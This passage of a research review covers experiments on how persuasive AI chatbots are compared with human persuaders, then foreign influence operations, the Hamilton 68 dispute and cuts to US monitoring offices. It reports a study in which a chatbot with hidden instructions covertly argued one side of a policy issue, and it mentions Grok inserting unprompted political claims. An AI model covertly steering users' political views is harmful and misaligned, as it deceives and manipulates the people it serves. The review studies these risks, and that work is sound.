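|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament's best performers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters' coaching consisted of two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They then made 54 percent more checkable claims per conversation, but their improvement in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from zero. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments did better than the AI's average by more than chance would explain.

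The AI lost its lead only in a condition where the researchers limited its replies to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. With the limits, its effect fell by 4.2 points, and its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

The most likely explanation is that the slower AI could fit in less information. Its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness. Participants' ratings also fit this explanation. When the AI was slowed, their ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, while their sense of being understood fell by only about 7. But the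 researchers changed length and speed together, so they cannot say how much of the loss came from fewer claims and how much from other effects, such as waiting a minute and a half for each reply.

An influence operation that works through short posts and comments would therefore lose much of this advantage, but it would keep the cost advantage. Even the slowed AI matched coached international debaters, whom few operations can afford to hire.

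The effects had mostly faded when the researchers surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. A lasting shift of about two points from one 14-minute conversation is still impressive, but a campaign that held these conversations in the spring would have little of the effect left by November.

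### Why an earlier review found no difference

By contrast, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found that AI and human persuaders differed by only 0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. It combined 12 estimates from seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total.

The review appeared in December 2025, but its search for studies ended that May. Five of its 12 estimates came from studies of GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old by then. Seven were for a single written message, which gives a chatbot no chance to answer objections. The results also varied much more than chance would explain, so the average of almost zero combines comparisons in which AI was more persuasive with others in which it was less persuasive. Hölbling and colleagues found signs that AI did better in conversation, but they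 warned that 12 estimates are too few to separate the effect of format from the effects of model and topic.

The human persuasion used for comparison also varied. Two of the 12 estimates come from Chen and colleagues, who compared a chatbot with videos. In their experiment on college fees for undocumented immigrants, the chatbot moved opinion about as much as the teacher's video did (0.363 scale points versus 0.349). The researchers had picked that video because it had worked so well in earlier research, so the similar result does not show that chatbots are weak.

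In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) repeated the comparison with newer models. On the same issue, four models available in August 2025 raised support by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short campaign video. The researchers attribute the increase over earlier experiments to better models, but the typical chatbot also wrote 614 words per conversation, more than twice as many as in those experiments. Given what happened when Hackenburg's team limited the length of the AI's answers, longer answers may explain part of the improvement.

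Chen, Kalla and Le also gave some models the instruction that had worked best in the *Science* experiments, which was to rely on facts. On average it made no difference, but it cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7. More informative messages are usually more persuasive, but telling a model to provide more information does not always make it more persuasive.

Recent conversation experiments are a better guide to current chatbots than the review's average. But the researchers recruited the audience, a weakness these experiments share with most of the studies in that review.

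### From opinions to petitions and donations

Signing a petition is a slightly greater commitment than saying you agree with something. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) gave 14,779 British adults the chance to sign a real petition after a conversation of about seven minutes. The petitions covered subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, and participants signed by entering their name and email address on a separate website. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the persuasive conversation raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

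The study that used debaters also included a donation experiment, in which participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over a control group, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

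These results show that chatbots can change behaviour, but their effects on behaviour may not match their effects on opinion. In the petition experiments, the versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that gained the most signatures. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues report correlations of 0.05 and 0.18 between the two effects, but these are based on only 15 and 8 versions, so few that even a fairly strong correlation could easily go undetected.

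A direct comparison of opinion change and petition signing provides better evidence. Instructing the chatbot to rely on facts about the issue was among the best approaches for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, while a mixture of all the techniques raised it by 23.7. The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the cause, and changed behaviour mainly among those who did. If elections work the same way, a chatbot might be better at getting a candidate's supporters to vote than the opinion experiments suggest. But signing a petition takes a minute, and nobody has tested this with actual votes.

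### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Users noticed at once. Many people worry about a quieter version, in which a company tells its chatbot to favour one side of an issue whenever it comes up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested the effect of doing this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

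The researchers built their own chatbot service, with web search, voice and a phone app, and emailed invitations to nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. People who joined spent four weeks using the service to get used to it. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

| Group | People | Chatbot for eight weeks | Conversation in the final survey |
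|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth | 1,422 | Covertly argued against the user's view of a universal basic income | Unrelated topic |
| Control | 1,106 | Ordinary | Unrelated topic |
| Single conversation | 632 | Ordinary | Openly argued against the user's view of a universal basic income |

A universal basic income is a regular payment from the government to everyone. The researchers chose it because few Americans have firm views on it and it fits naturally into conversations about jobs or money. The stealth chatbot's hidden instructions limited it to mentioning the idea once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted. All participants were paid for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

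Even so, the chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had encountered any mention of it. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. That nearly doubled the number of people exposed, but 40 percent of the stealth group still never encountered a mention. Overall, the chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations.

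At the end, the covert arguments had moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (interval 0 to 0.069), while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations. For a proposal that the government pay every adult $1,500 a month, those effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points of support.

Low exposure explains only part of the gap. The stealth instructions raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the instructions affected nobody else, the effect on people who heard an argument is roughly

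0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

which is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. More exposure didn't help either. The researchers used people's conversations from before the experiment to predict how many openings each would give the chatbot. The third with the most predicted openings went on to have 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further.

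The arguments were probably too slight. The sentences that named basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, while the openly persuasive chatbot wrote 212. In a separate test, the researchers gave the chatbot a similar hidden instruction to present social media favourably, then paid people to discuss that subject with it. These conversations moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and most of the effect remained three weeks later. So a chatbot with a hidden instruction can persuade people when they are already discussing the subject.

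### What users noticed

The stealth group rated the chatbot as more biased and more intent on persuading them than the control group did, by about 0.13 points on a five-point scale in each case. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company trying this could drive customers away.

A company could reasonably worry about that, but the evidence for it is modest. During the experiment, the stealth group used and trusted the chatbot about as much as the control group did. The 0.13-point difference appears in an average over hundreds of people whom researchers asked about bias, and it doesn't mean that a typical user would have spotted the manipulation.

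Suspicion of a chatbot can also make it less persuasive. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception with ChatGPT. Some first read a warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party, with a picture of OpenAI's chief executive beside a politician from the other side. The warning reduced persuasion by 28 percent, and people who had seen it argued back more. Chatbots will probably become less persuasive as politicians attack them for bias, although most of the effect remained even after this blunt warning.

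### How far the stealth result reaches

Several features of the experiment made persuasion easier than usual. Basic income is not a partisan issue for most Americans, participants were paid to keep talking, and the researchers steered them towards economics. Promoting a candidate in a bitter election would probably be less effective. Abortion and immigration also came up less often than economic problems on the researchers' service (in 0.04 percent and 0.3 percent of conversations, compared with 1.8 percent).

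Other features of the experiment made persuasion harder. The researchers deliberately restrained the chatbot. They did not train a model to persuade or give it slanted sources, as a determined company could. Participants had used the service for only a month before the arguments began, and the consent form had told them they might see persuasive material. The participants were also unusual, since fewer than one in a thousand of those invited enrolled.

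The result is less precise than the paper's title suggests. The interval for the effect on support for the $1,500 payment runs from −1.6 to 3.7 percentage points, so the experiment cannot exclude a three-point shift, which would be large for a political campaign. It does show that the covert effect is far smaller than the effect of an open conversation in the same population, which is the comparison the researchers designed it to make.

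### How often people discuss elections with chatbots

Outside an experiment, a chatbot's opportunity to persuade depends on what people ask it. According to Pew Research Center (2026), Americans mostly use chatbots to search for information and do tasks at work. The table separates figures on political use that count people from those that count conversations.

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| US adults who use chatbots (Pew, June 2026) | about 50% |
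| Registered voters who planned to seek political information from them (May 2026) | 15% |
| US adults who had used one for information about the 2026 election (Pew, October 2026) | 8% |
| Grok and ChatGPT queries about politics, in two collections | 5–18% |
| American conversations with Claude about politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% |
| American conversations with Claude about elections or voting | 0.51% |
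| American conversations with Claude that asked for a voting recommendation | 0.01% |

The figure for all chatbot users comes from States United's *AI and Elections* (2026), and the 15 percent figure from *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026). *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports the 8 percent figure and the Grok and ChatGPT figures, which come from political scientist Jonathan Nagler. Velez and colleagues cite the Claude figures, which Anthropic calculated from 250,000 conversations in the last week of September 2026.

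Eight percent of adults is about 20 million people, so many people do ask chatbots about elections. This is consistent with elections making up a tiny share of conversations, because a person who uses a chatbot every day may ask about the election only once. The Claude figures may not apply to other chatbots. In surveys by Epoch AI, only about 4 percent of American adults had used Claude in the past week.

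Most of these questions ask for facts, such as the date of an election, and Nagler found that requests for a judgement were much rarer. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* also found that American users wanted information more than recommendations, and asked for more of it near elections. A chatbot could slant a factual answer, but it has little room to make a nine-minute argument when someone asks about polling hours.

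Counting chatbot conversations also misses people who read AI summaries above their search results without meaning to consult AI. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* predicted that far more voters would encounter AI this way than through chatbots. Those summaries are short and don't reply to the reader, so the conversation experiments provide little evidence about how persuasive the summaries are.

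### Why exposure can matter more than persuasiveness

Ben Tappin, a co-author of several of these experiments, argues that exposure matters more than persuasiveness in mass persuasion online. The number of people persuaded is the number exposed multiplied by the average effect on each. In the experiments above, the effects range from about 1 point to a little over 20, while the number of people who see a piece of online content ranges from almost nobody to tens of millions. Because exposure varies so much more, it usually determines how many people are persuaded. An operator that doubles its chatbot's persuasiveness gains less than one that reaches ten times as many people.

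The two factors are not independent. A chatbot that raises politics more often will expose more people, but it will also annoy more of them. In the stealth experiment, people with more exposure showed no extra persuasion, so counting everyone who saw a political remark would be misleading. The count needs to cover people who took part in a real argument, and they are much harder to find.

Tappin's argument also applies better to outsiders than to AI companies. A foreign operator has to find an audience, but OpenAI and Google already have one, so the harder part for them would be persuading people without getting caught. Finding an audience could become less of an obstacle for outsiders too, if people come to rely on chatbots as advisers or companions and bring political questions to them unprompted.

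Chen and colleagues followed the political scientist John Zaller in dividing persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. To estimate how many people would receive a message, they advertised a political chatbot on Facebook and Instagram and offered a dollar for talking to it. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 (0.9 percent) wrote to the chatbot at least twice. If the same share of 130 million adults responded, the chatbot would have about 1.1 million conversations. Assuming that each conversation had the five-point effect that remained after five weeks in the survey experiment, the researchers estimated a total effect of 57,000 votes.

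The researchers estimated a cost of $48 to $74 per vote for chatbots, depending on how they recruited people, and $100 per vote for video advertisements. This comparison heavily favours the chatbot because they assumed that all of its survey effect would carry over to votes, but only 1 percent of the video's, which was the lowest answer their experts gave. With the experts' median answer of 14 percent, a vote gained by video would cost about $7, making the chatbot the more expensive option.

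### From one conversation to an electorate

The same approach gives a rough estimate for a candidate. Suppose that an operator advertises a chatbot to 100 million American voters about a month before an election, and that the chatbot argues openly for one side. Then

votes changed = voters × share who have the conversation × immediate effect × share of the effect left on election day × carry-over from survey to real life

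Multiplying the middle values below gives 100,000,000 × 0.009 × 0.04 × 0.36 × 0.5, or about 6,500 votes. The last two columns show the result when one input is set to its low or high value and the others stay at their middle values.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Votes at low | Votes at high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share who have the conversation | 0.1% | 0.9% | 8% | 720 | 57,600 |
| Immediate effect (points) | 2 | 4 | 10 | 3,240 | 16,200 |
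| Left on election day | 14% | 36% | 100% | 2,520 | 18,000 |
| Carry-over to real life | 20% | 50% | 100% | 2,590 | 12,960 |

The low value for the share of people who have the conversation is roughly what an operator would get by paying every American on Prolific, a survey platform with about 110,000 active US users. The middle value is the response rate to Chen and colleagues' advertisement. The high value is Pew's 8 percent, which would require persuading everyone who asked any chatbot about the election. The middle effect comes from Lin and colleagues' American experiment, the high effect comes from their foreign experiments, and the low effect is half the middle one. Treating one point on their preference scale as one voter in a hundred changing sides probably overstates the effect.

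The values for how much of the effect remains over time come from the follow-ups after one month and after five to ten months, with 100 percent for a conversation on the eve of the election. Nobody has measured how much of the effect carries over to ordinary use. For that share, the low value is roughly the effect on people who heard the stealth chatbot's arguments divided by the effect of the open conversation, the high value is the one Chen and colleagues assumed, and the middle value is a guess.

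Exposure affects the estimate most: varying it across its range changes the result by a factor of 80, while varying any of the other three inputs changes it by a factor of five to seven. Even with those three at their highest, an audience of 0.9 percent yields 90,000 votes, or 0.09 percent of the electorate. That is about a third of the share that would have had to switch sides in three states to reverse the 2016 result. With all four inputs at their highest, the total is 800,000 votes, enough to decide a close election, but reaching it would require controlling every major chatbot on the last day of the campaign.

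A company that secretly changed its own chatbot would start with a large audience. Suppose a fifth of voters used it (an invented figure) and it moved them by the 1 percentage point Velez and colleagues estimated. That would be 200,000 votes, about 30 times the middle estimate in the table. The effect per person is similar, at 1 point here and 0.7 points in the middle estimate once fading and carry-over are included, so nearly all of the difference comes from the size of the audience.

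The true number for a candidate would probably be lower, because voters hold firmer views on candidates than on basic income and elections came up in fewer than 1 percent of conversations on the researchers' service. But the effect estimated at 1 point could be zero or more than three points, and multiplying the estimate by millions of users also multiplies that uncertainty.

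## Who overstates or understates these effects, and what does each error cost?

When the evidence allows for anything from no effect to several percentage points, people can quote whichever estimate suits them. People who sell influence, people paid to detect it, and losing candidates have reason to quote large effects, while winning candidates, accused governments, and companies whose products carried the messages have reason to quote small ones. In experiments, alarm about disinformation has slightly lowered people's satisfaction with democracy. The United States has closed or shrunk most of the offices that monitored foreign influence operations, for stated reasons that had little to do with whether such operations work.

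### The Social Design Agency's files

The Russian campaign Doppelganger began in 2022 and aimed to weaken foreign support for Ukraine, according to the Psychological Defence Research Institute's *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* (2025). Its operators copied news sites such as *The Washington Post* and Germany's *Bild*. They planted one story on each copy, pointed the other links to the real site, and posted comments on social media to draw readers to the planted story.

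The Social Design Agency, a Moscow contractor with just over 100 staff, did much of this work for Russia's presidential administration. In August 2024 an anonymous source gave about 3,000 of its files to the news organisations *Süddeutsche Zeitung* in Germany and Delfi in Estonia. Thomas Rid read the files and discussed them in *Making Sense of the Doppelganger Disinformation Operation, with Thomas Rid* (Jurecic, Rid and Patja, 2024).

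One spreadsheet listed 163 press reports about the agency's work. A promotional video for the presidential administration mentioned in its first sentence that the West had exposed the campaign and named it Doppelganger. Some internal reports boasted of this exposure before giving any figures on what the agency had done. Rid concludes that the agency most needed to impress the Kremlin, which was paying for the work.

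The agency also sometimes claimed, without good evidence, that American politicians, including the Republican congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene, had amplified its messages. Much of the leaked material was sales literature for a client, so Rid decided that he could not accept its claims of success as proof. Readers tend to trust leaked documents more readily, because the writers did not expect outsiders to see them. Cambridge Analytica's brochure was unreliable for the same reason as the agency's sales literature. Rid adds that Cold War operators also exaggerated how easily they could measure their effects, and some later admitted doing so to win money and promotions.

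Rid also argues that exposure now strengthens an operation instead of ending it. The files support this for the agency's standing with its client, but they don't show that exposure won over more readers abroad. A newspaper that reports on a fake *Bild* article spreads word of it, but also warns readers that it is fake. The selection of files may also be misleading, because nobody knows who leaked them and someone seems to have removed the information about American victims.

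A later leak of 73 files describes "Project 2026", a plan for Wikipedia-style reference sites, media outlets and fake think tanks meant to influence what people believe and what chatbots say about politics. Bloomberg News reported on the files in June 2026, in a story that Jewish World Review republished. The files are good evidence of what the agency wanted to do, but a contractor's proposal is a poor guide to what it can achieve.

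### Losers, winners and the press

The 2016 election result gave America's two main parties opposite reasons to misjudge Russian interference. The American Foreign Policy Council says that Republicans, long the more hawkish party on Russia, dismissed the interference to defend the legitimacy of Trump's victory, while Democrats, who had expected to win, began warning about Russian disinformation. The council sees no credible evidence that disinformation decided the vote.

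These positions can change with the election result. Before the 2026 midterms, senior Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees prepared for the possibility that Trump would allege foreign interference to discredit unfavourable results (News From The States, *Dems in Congress say they're wary Trump won't accept results of election*, 2026). This was a prediction by his opponents, who had their own reasons to make it.

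News outlets also have an incentive to exaggerate, because successful propaganda makes a better story than propaganda nobody noticed. In 2024 Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Russian propaganda had "infected" a good part of his party's base. NBC News then reported that Republican lawmakers were "parroting" covert foreign disinformation.

*Don't Hype the Disinformation Threat* (Belogolova, Foster, Rid and Wilde, 2024) traces a supposed example of Russian influence, a false story that advisers to Ukraine's president had bought two yachts for $75 million. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene linked to a version on a site run by Russian intelligence, and Senator J. D. Vance repeated the claim two weeks later. But the rumour was already circulating on the fringes of the American right, and Vance had alluded to it in July 2023, five months before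 the Russian site picked it up, so he did not get it from that site. The site may still have helped to spread the story, because it gave Greene something that looked like a news report to share.

### The dispute over Hamilton 68

The Alliance for Securing Democracy, part of the German Marshall Fund think tank, launched a public dashboard called Hamilton 68 in August 2017. It showed the hashtags, topics and websites promoted by more than 600 Twitter accounts that the Alliance had linked to Russian influence activities. The Alliance kept the list secret. Journalists and politicians often cited the dashboard as evidence of what "Russian bots" were doing.

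In January 2023 the journalist Matt Taibbi published Twitter's internal messages about the dashboard in a series of posts called The Twitter Files. Twitter staff had examined the accounts and judged them "neither strongly Russian nor strongly bots". Yoel Roth, who worked on trust and safety, suggested an ultimatum: "you release the list or we do". Some colleagues worried about confronting a politically connected organisation, and The Washington Times (2023) reports that Twitter's executives decided not to challenge the claims publicly. In Racket News' *Responding to Hamilton 68*, Taibbi called the affair "one of the great media frauds of all time".

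The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Fact Sheet* replies that the Alliance never described all the accounts as Russian bots in its published method. An algorithm chose the most influential accounts in networks that engaged with Russian propaganda, and staff did not check them all individually. The Alliance had explained that some accounts were bots, some trolls and some real users, many of them outside Russia. It says it kept the list secret to protect people from harassment.

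These published explanations count against the charge of fraud. But the Alliance kept the dashboard running for sixteen months while, as the Alliance itself says, people consistently misunderstood it. Keeping the list of accounts secret also made independent checks very difficult. Twitter could check the accounts, but it had a commercial reason to prefer a smaller estimate of Russian activity on its platform.

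In the dispute over #releasethememo, a hashtag calling for the release of a Republican memo about the FBI, both sides could cite true facts. Twitter's data later showed more than 5,000 mentions by accounts it tied to foreign operations. The Alliance's own earlier analysis had put Russian-linked accounts at a "very, very small percentage" of total engagement. Russian accounts did take part, but these figures are no evidence that they made the hashtag popular. Even with a perfect list of Russian accounts, the dashboard could not have shown whether they persuaded anyone, because it counted only what the accounts posted.

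Belogolova and her co-authors point out that a big exposé can bring an organisation press coverage, grants, investment and a larger budget. Rid told Hendrix it was unclear whether firms around Moscow or around Washington made more money by exaggerating the effects of influence operations to their sponsors.

### Who benefits from a small estimate

At a conference in November 2016, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it "a pretty crazy idea" that fake news on his platform had influenced the election. Nobody had studied the question by then, so dismissing it was threat deflation even if the effect was tiny. He said the following year that he regretted the remark.

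Platforms can also play down an operation for good reasons. Belogolova told Hendrix that Meta published its reports on covert networks regularly, partly to make them boring. The company sometimes added that an operation had reached few people or that its operators were bad at their jobs. This discourages panic and gives operators less to boast about. Such assessments also suit Meta, which holds most of the data outsiders would need to check them. AI companies are in a similar position when they assess operations that used their chatbots.

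Accused governments usually deny that the operation existed, which avoids any argument over what it achieved. In Helsinki with Trump in July 2018, Vladimir Putin said that the Russian state had never interfered in American affairs. The same operation can be denied in public and exaggerated in private. The Social Design Agency boasted to the Kremlin about its work, but its website does not list the Kremlin as a client.

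### The argument against hype

Belogolova, Foster, Rid and Wilde argue that foreign operators mostly amplify existing political divisions and seldom create new ones. In the 1980s, for example, Soviet and East German intelligence spread the claim that the American army had created HIV in a laboratory. Historians have found that the story began with far-left activists in the United States. Blaming foreigners for such beliefs lets American politicians avoid dealing with the domestic causes. It also lets them dismiss critics, as when Nancy Pelosi, a former Speaker of the House, suggested that some protesters against the war in Gaza had connections to Russia.

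They also argue that exaggeration helps the operators by spreading the idea that foreigners control American politicians and voters. Before exposing an operation, they want officials and researchers to ask whether they have hard evidence that they can share, and whether publicity would revive a story that few people had seen or damage trust in public institutions. But they also warn that playing down the threat leaves the public unprepared.

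Gavin Wilde, a former official at the US National Security Council, argues in *From Panic to Policy* (2024) that subversion through the media seems to succeed only under certain political conditions, so research and policy that concentrate on foreign online manipulation may be misplaced. In the conversation with Hendrix, he also criticised the debate over the 2024 law that could ban TikTok. He thought the law's supporters treated Americans as if anyone with a few fake accounts could shape their beliefs.

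One reply is that an average can hide serious harm to particular groups or in particular countries. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2024) make this point in *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse*, even though they criticise alarmism. They think disinformation may matter a good deal in fringe communities, in countries with weak media, such as Myanmar, and in places under sustained foreign pressure, such as Taiwan. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) describes research moving from early claims of powerful effects, to claims of almost none, to the view that particular falsehoods matter in particular circumstances.

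Others object that elections are too narrow a test. Scientific American's *Disinformation Is the Real Threat to Democracy and Public Health* includes vaccine denial and climate denial among the harms. Van der Linden, McIntyre and Lewandowsky (2024) had already challenged the idea that concern about disinformation is a moral panic. These are good reasons to take falsehoods seriously, but domestic politicians and activists spread many of those falsehoods, so the harms don't show that foreign operations are effective.

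The essay's advice on publicity is harder to apply than it looks. Shortly before the 2024 election, a Russian video appeared to show someone destroying postal ballots in Pennsylvania. Just Security's *What Just Happened?* credits American intelligence officials with helping to debunk it quickly. Silence would have been a poor choice because the video was already viral. Ignoring a minor operation may be wise, but officials can tell it is minor only if someone is monitoring it.

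The essay also states flatly that foreign disinformation does not influence a significant proportion of Americans. The Twitter studies support this claim for social media posts. It is less certain for stolen emails, which Rid himself considers the more important kind of operation in 2016.

Nobody has counted how often people make each error. Rid thinks Americans almost ignored influence operations before November 2016 and were overstating them by late 2017. Overstatements appear in headlines, while a decision not to investigate leaves little trace, so public examples will tend to make overstatement look more common than it is.

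### Perception hacking and the effects of alarm

Perception hacking means gaining influence by making people believe that an operation is powerful, regardless of what it has achieved. The Internet Research Agency clearly attempted this in 2018, when it used a website to tell Americans that they were powerless. The agency apparently wanted people to know it was behind the site, since the address was usaira.ru and the registration details listed a company that American prosecutors had already indicted.

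An operation like this needs few readers of its own if journalists and politicians repeat its boast. Whether it does any damage depends on how people react to hearing that disinformation is everywhere. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch tested this in May 2022 by randomly assigning 1,790 Americans to three groups. One group read an alarming article about disinformation. Another read a balanced article that cited the same studies but added evidence that disinformation's reach and effects are limited. A control group read nothing.

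The table gives the difference from the control group on seven-point scales, with 95 percent intervals in brackets.

| Outcome | Alarming article | Balanced article |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing made-up news as a problem | 0.17 (0.03 to 0.32) | −0.81 (−0.98 to −0.63) |
| Satisfaction with American democracy | −0.19 (−0.37 to −0.01) | 0.00 (−0.18 to 0.19) |
| Support for restricting speech online | 0.19 (0.01 to 0.38) | 0.02 (−0.16 to 0.20) |
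| Acceptance of election results | −0.10 (−0.32 to 0.12) | 0.08 (−0.14 to 0.30) |
| Support for open political debate | −0.10 (−0.29 to 0.09) | 0.01 (−0.18 to 0.20) |
| Support for democracy as a system | −0.03 (−0.14 to 0.09) | 0.04 (−0.08 to 0.15) |

The alarming article made people slightly less satisfied with democracy and slightly more willing to restrict speech. Both intervals only just exclude zero, so the true effects could be negligible. The width of the interval for satisfaction implies an effect of about 0.12 standard deviations, compared with the average relationship of 0.05 standard deviations that Eady and colleagues found between Russian tweets and people's political positions. But the article was more likely to show an effect, because participants had to keep it on screen for at least 30 seconds and answered the questions immediately afterwards, while most Twitter users received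 few Russian posts.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch expect the effects of alarm to accumulate as people hear more warnings. That may happen, but the experiment tested only one article, and most persuasive effects that researchers have tracked over time faded. The control group already rated the problem of made-up news at 5.6 out of 7, which left little room for another warning to add to the fear.

The balanced article lowered concern about made-up news almost five times as much as the alarming article raised it, but satisfaction with democracy didn't change. If fear of disinformation directly caused dissatisfaction, reducing that fear should have raised satisfaction. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that people respond more readily to alarm than to reassurance. The alarming article's tone may also have affected readers in a way that the question about made-up news didn't measure.

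In the control group, people who saw made-up news as a bigger problem were less satisfied with democracy (a correlation of −0.18) and more willing to restrict speech (0.37), but these correlations can't show which came first. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch also cite experiments in which general warnings about disinformation made people doubt accurate information as well as false claims. A warning can therefore damage trust in good reporting even if the threat it describes is real.

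None of this directly measures trust in elections. The question about election results was whether people should accept them even if the winning side had repeatedly used false arguments. Someone could agree and still believe that officials had miscounted the votes. The experiment found no significant change in acceptance, but the confidence interval includes a fall larger than the one in satisfaction.

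Alarm can also lead institutions to act, as when Romania's Constitutional Court annulled an election without estimating how many votes a covert campaign had changed.

### Why the US offices closed

The American government began cutting back its work on foreign influence shortly before Trump returned to office. The table lists the main changes, with figures from several sources, including the Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026).

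| Office | Change | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|
| Global Engagement Center, State Department | Closed in December 2024 after Congress did not renew its mandate | Became a smaller office |
| Its successor at the State Department | Closed in April 2025 | About 80 contractors and 40 employees |
| FBI task force on foreign influence | Closed in early 2025 | Not given |
| Election disinformation staff, Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Removed in 2025 | More than a dozen people |
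| Foreign Malign Influence Center, Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) | Cut back from August 2025 | At least $7 million a year |

The Global Engagement Center closed under President Biden, as reported in KSL's *US State Department closing office aimed at countering foreign disinformation*. The staff figures for its successor come from ASIS International (2025). By law, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence cannot formally close its own centre until 2028. Landay reported that the reorganisation eliminated that centre, while Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told Newsday that the office's director, Tulsi Gabbard, was ending it "in all but name".

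Officials mainly justified the closures by citing censorship, waste and duplication. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the State Department's office had cost more than $50 million a year and had silenced Americans, according to The Christian Post's *Trump admin closes State Dept. foreign disinformation office*. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Applauds Ending of Biden-Era Censorship Program* (2025), Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, called the office's predecessor an assault on free speech. Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI task force to free resources for more pressing priorities and to prevent what she called weaponization. She came closest to judging the size of the threat, but her order included no estimate of any effect.

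ODNI's *Fact Sheet* argues that the Foreign Malign Influence Center duplicated work by other intelligence units. This argument assumes that someone should monitor foreign operations. The fact sheet also alleges that the centre's predecessor coordinated with social media companies over a *New York Post* story about Joe Biden's son in October 2020. Just Security replies that the centre never recommended censoring anyone, but its examples come from 2024, so they don't settle what happened in 2020.

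The fact sheet also calls the intelligence agencies' 2017 assessment of Russian interference "manufactured", and says it falsely claimed that Putin wanted to help Trump. This accusation concerns Russia's aims rather than any effect on votes. It is hard to accept, because the Senate Intelligence Committee found that the Internet Research Agency's posts almost always favoured Trump.

So there is little sign that officials closed these offices because they concluded that influence operations don't work. Rubio's later instructions suggest the opposite. *American Diplomats to Fight Propaganda … on X* (Uren, 2026) reports that in April 2026 he told American embassies to counter foreign propaganda with help from local influencers, AI tools and Community Notes, the user-written corrections on X. Uren objects that Community Notes checks individual claims and does little to uncover organised campaigns.

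Earlier exaggeration may still have made the closures easier. Disputes such as the one over Hamilton 68 let critics portray research on foreign influence as a way to discredit conservatives. But Republicans had other grievances, including the treatment of the *New York Post* story, and nobody has shown how much difference the exaggeration made.

### What the cuts and lost data removed

During the 2024 election, CISA ran a war room to share intelligence with state and local officials, and briefed reporters every few hours. In 2026 it planned to be largely absent on election day, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026). American intelligence agencies were still tracking Russian, Chinese and Iranian efforts. But CNN, quoted in Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026), found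 that the channels for warning election officials were at their weakest since 2016. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) also describes weaker cooperation with states and industry. A reporter interviewed in PBS's *Election officials sound alarm over political interference in midterms* counted about 75 or more federal election staff who had resigned, been forced out or seen their teams dismantled.

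These figures describe lost capacity, and nobody has shown that an operation succeeded because of the cuts. Researchers at Clemson University and Graphika were able to link the fake video about James Talarico to a Russian network without a federal office, partly because the video was public. Government agencies matter more where the evidence is secret, such as an intercepted payment or an intelligence officer's instructions. Belogolova told Hendrix that governments had given platforms useful intelligence that the companies could not have found themselves.

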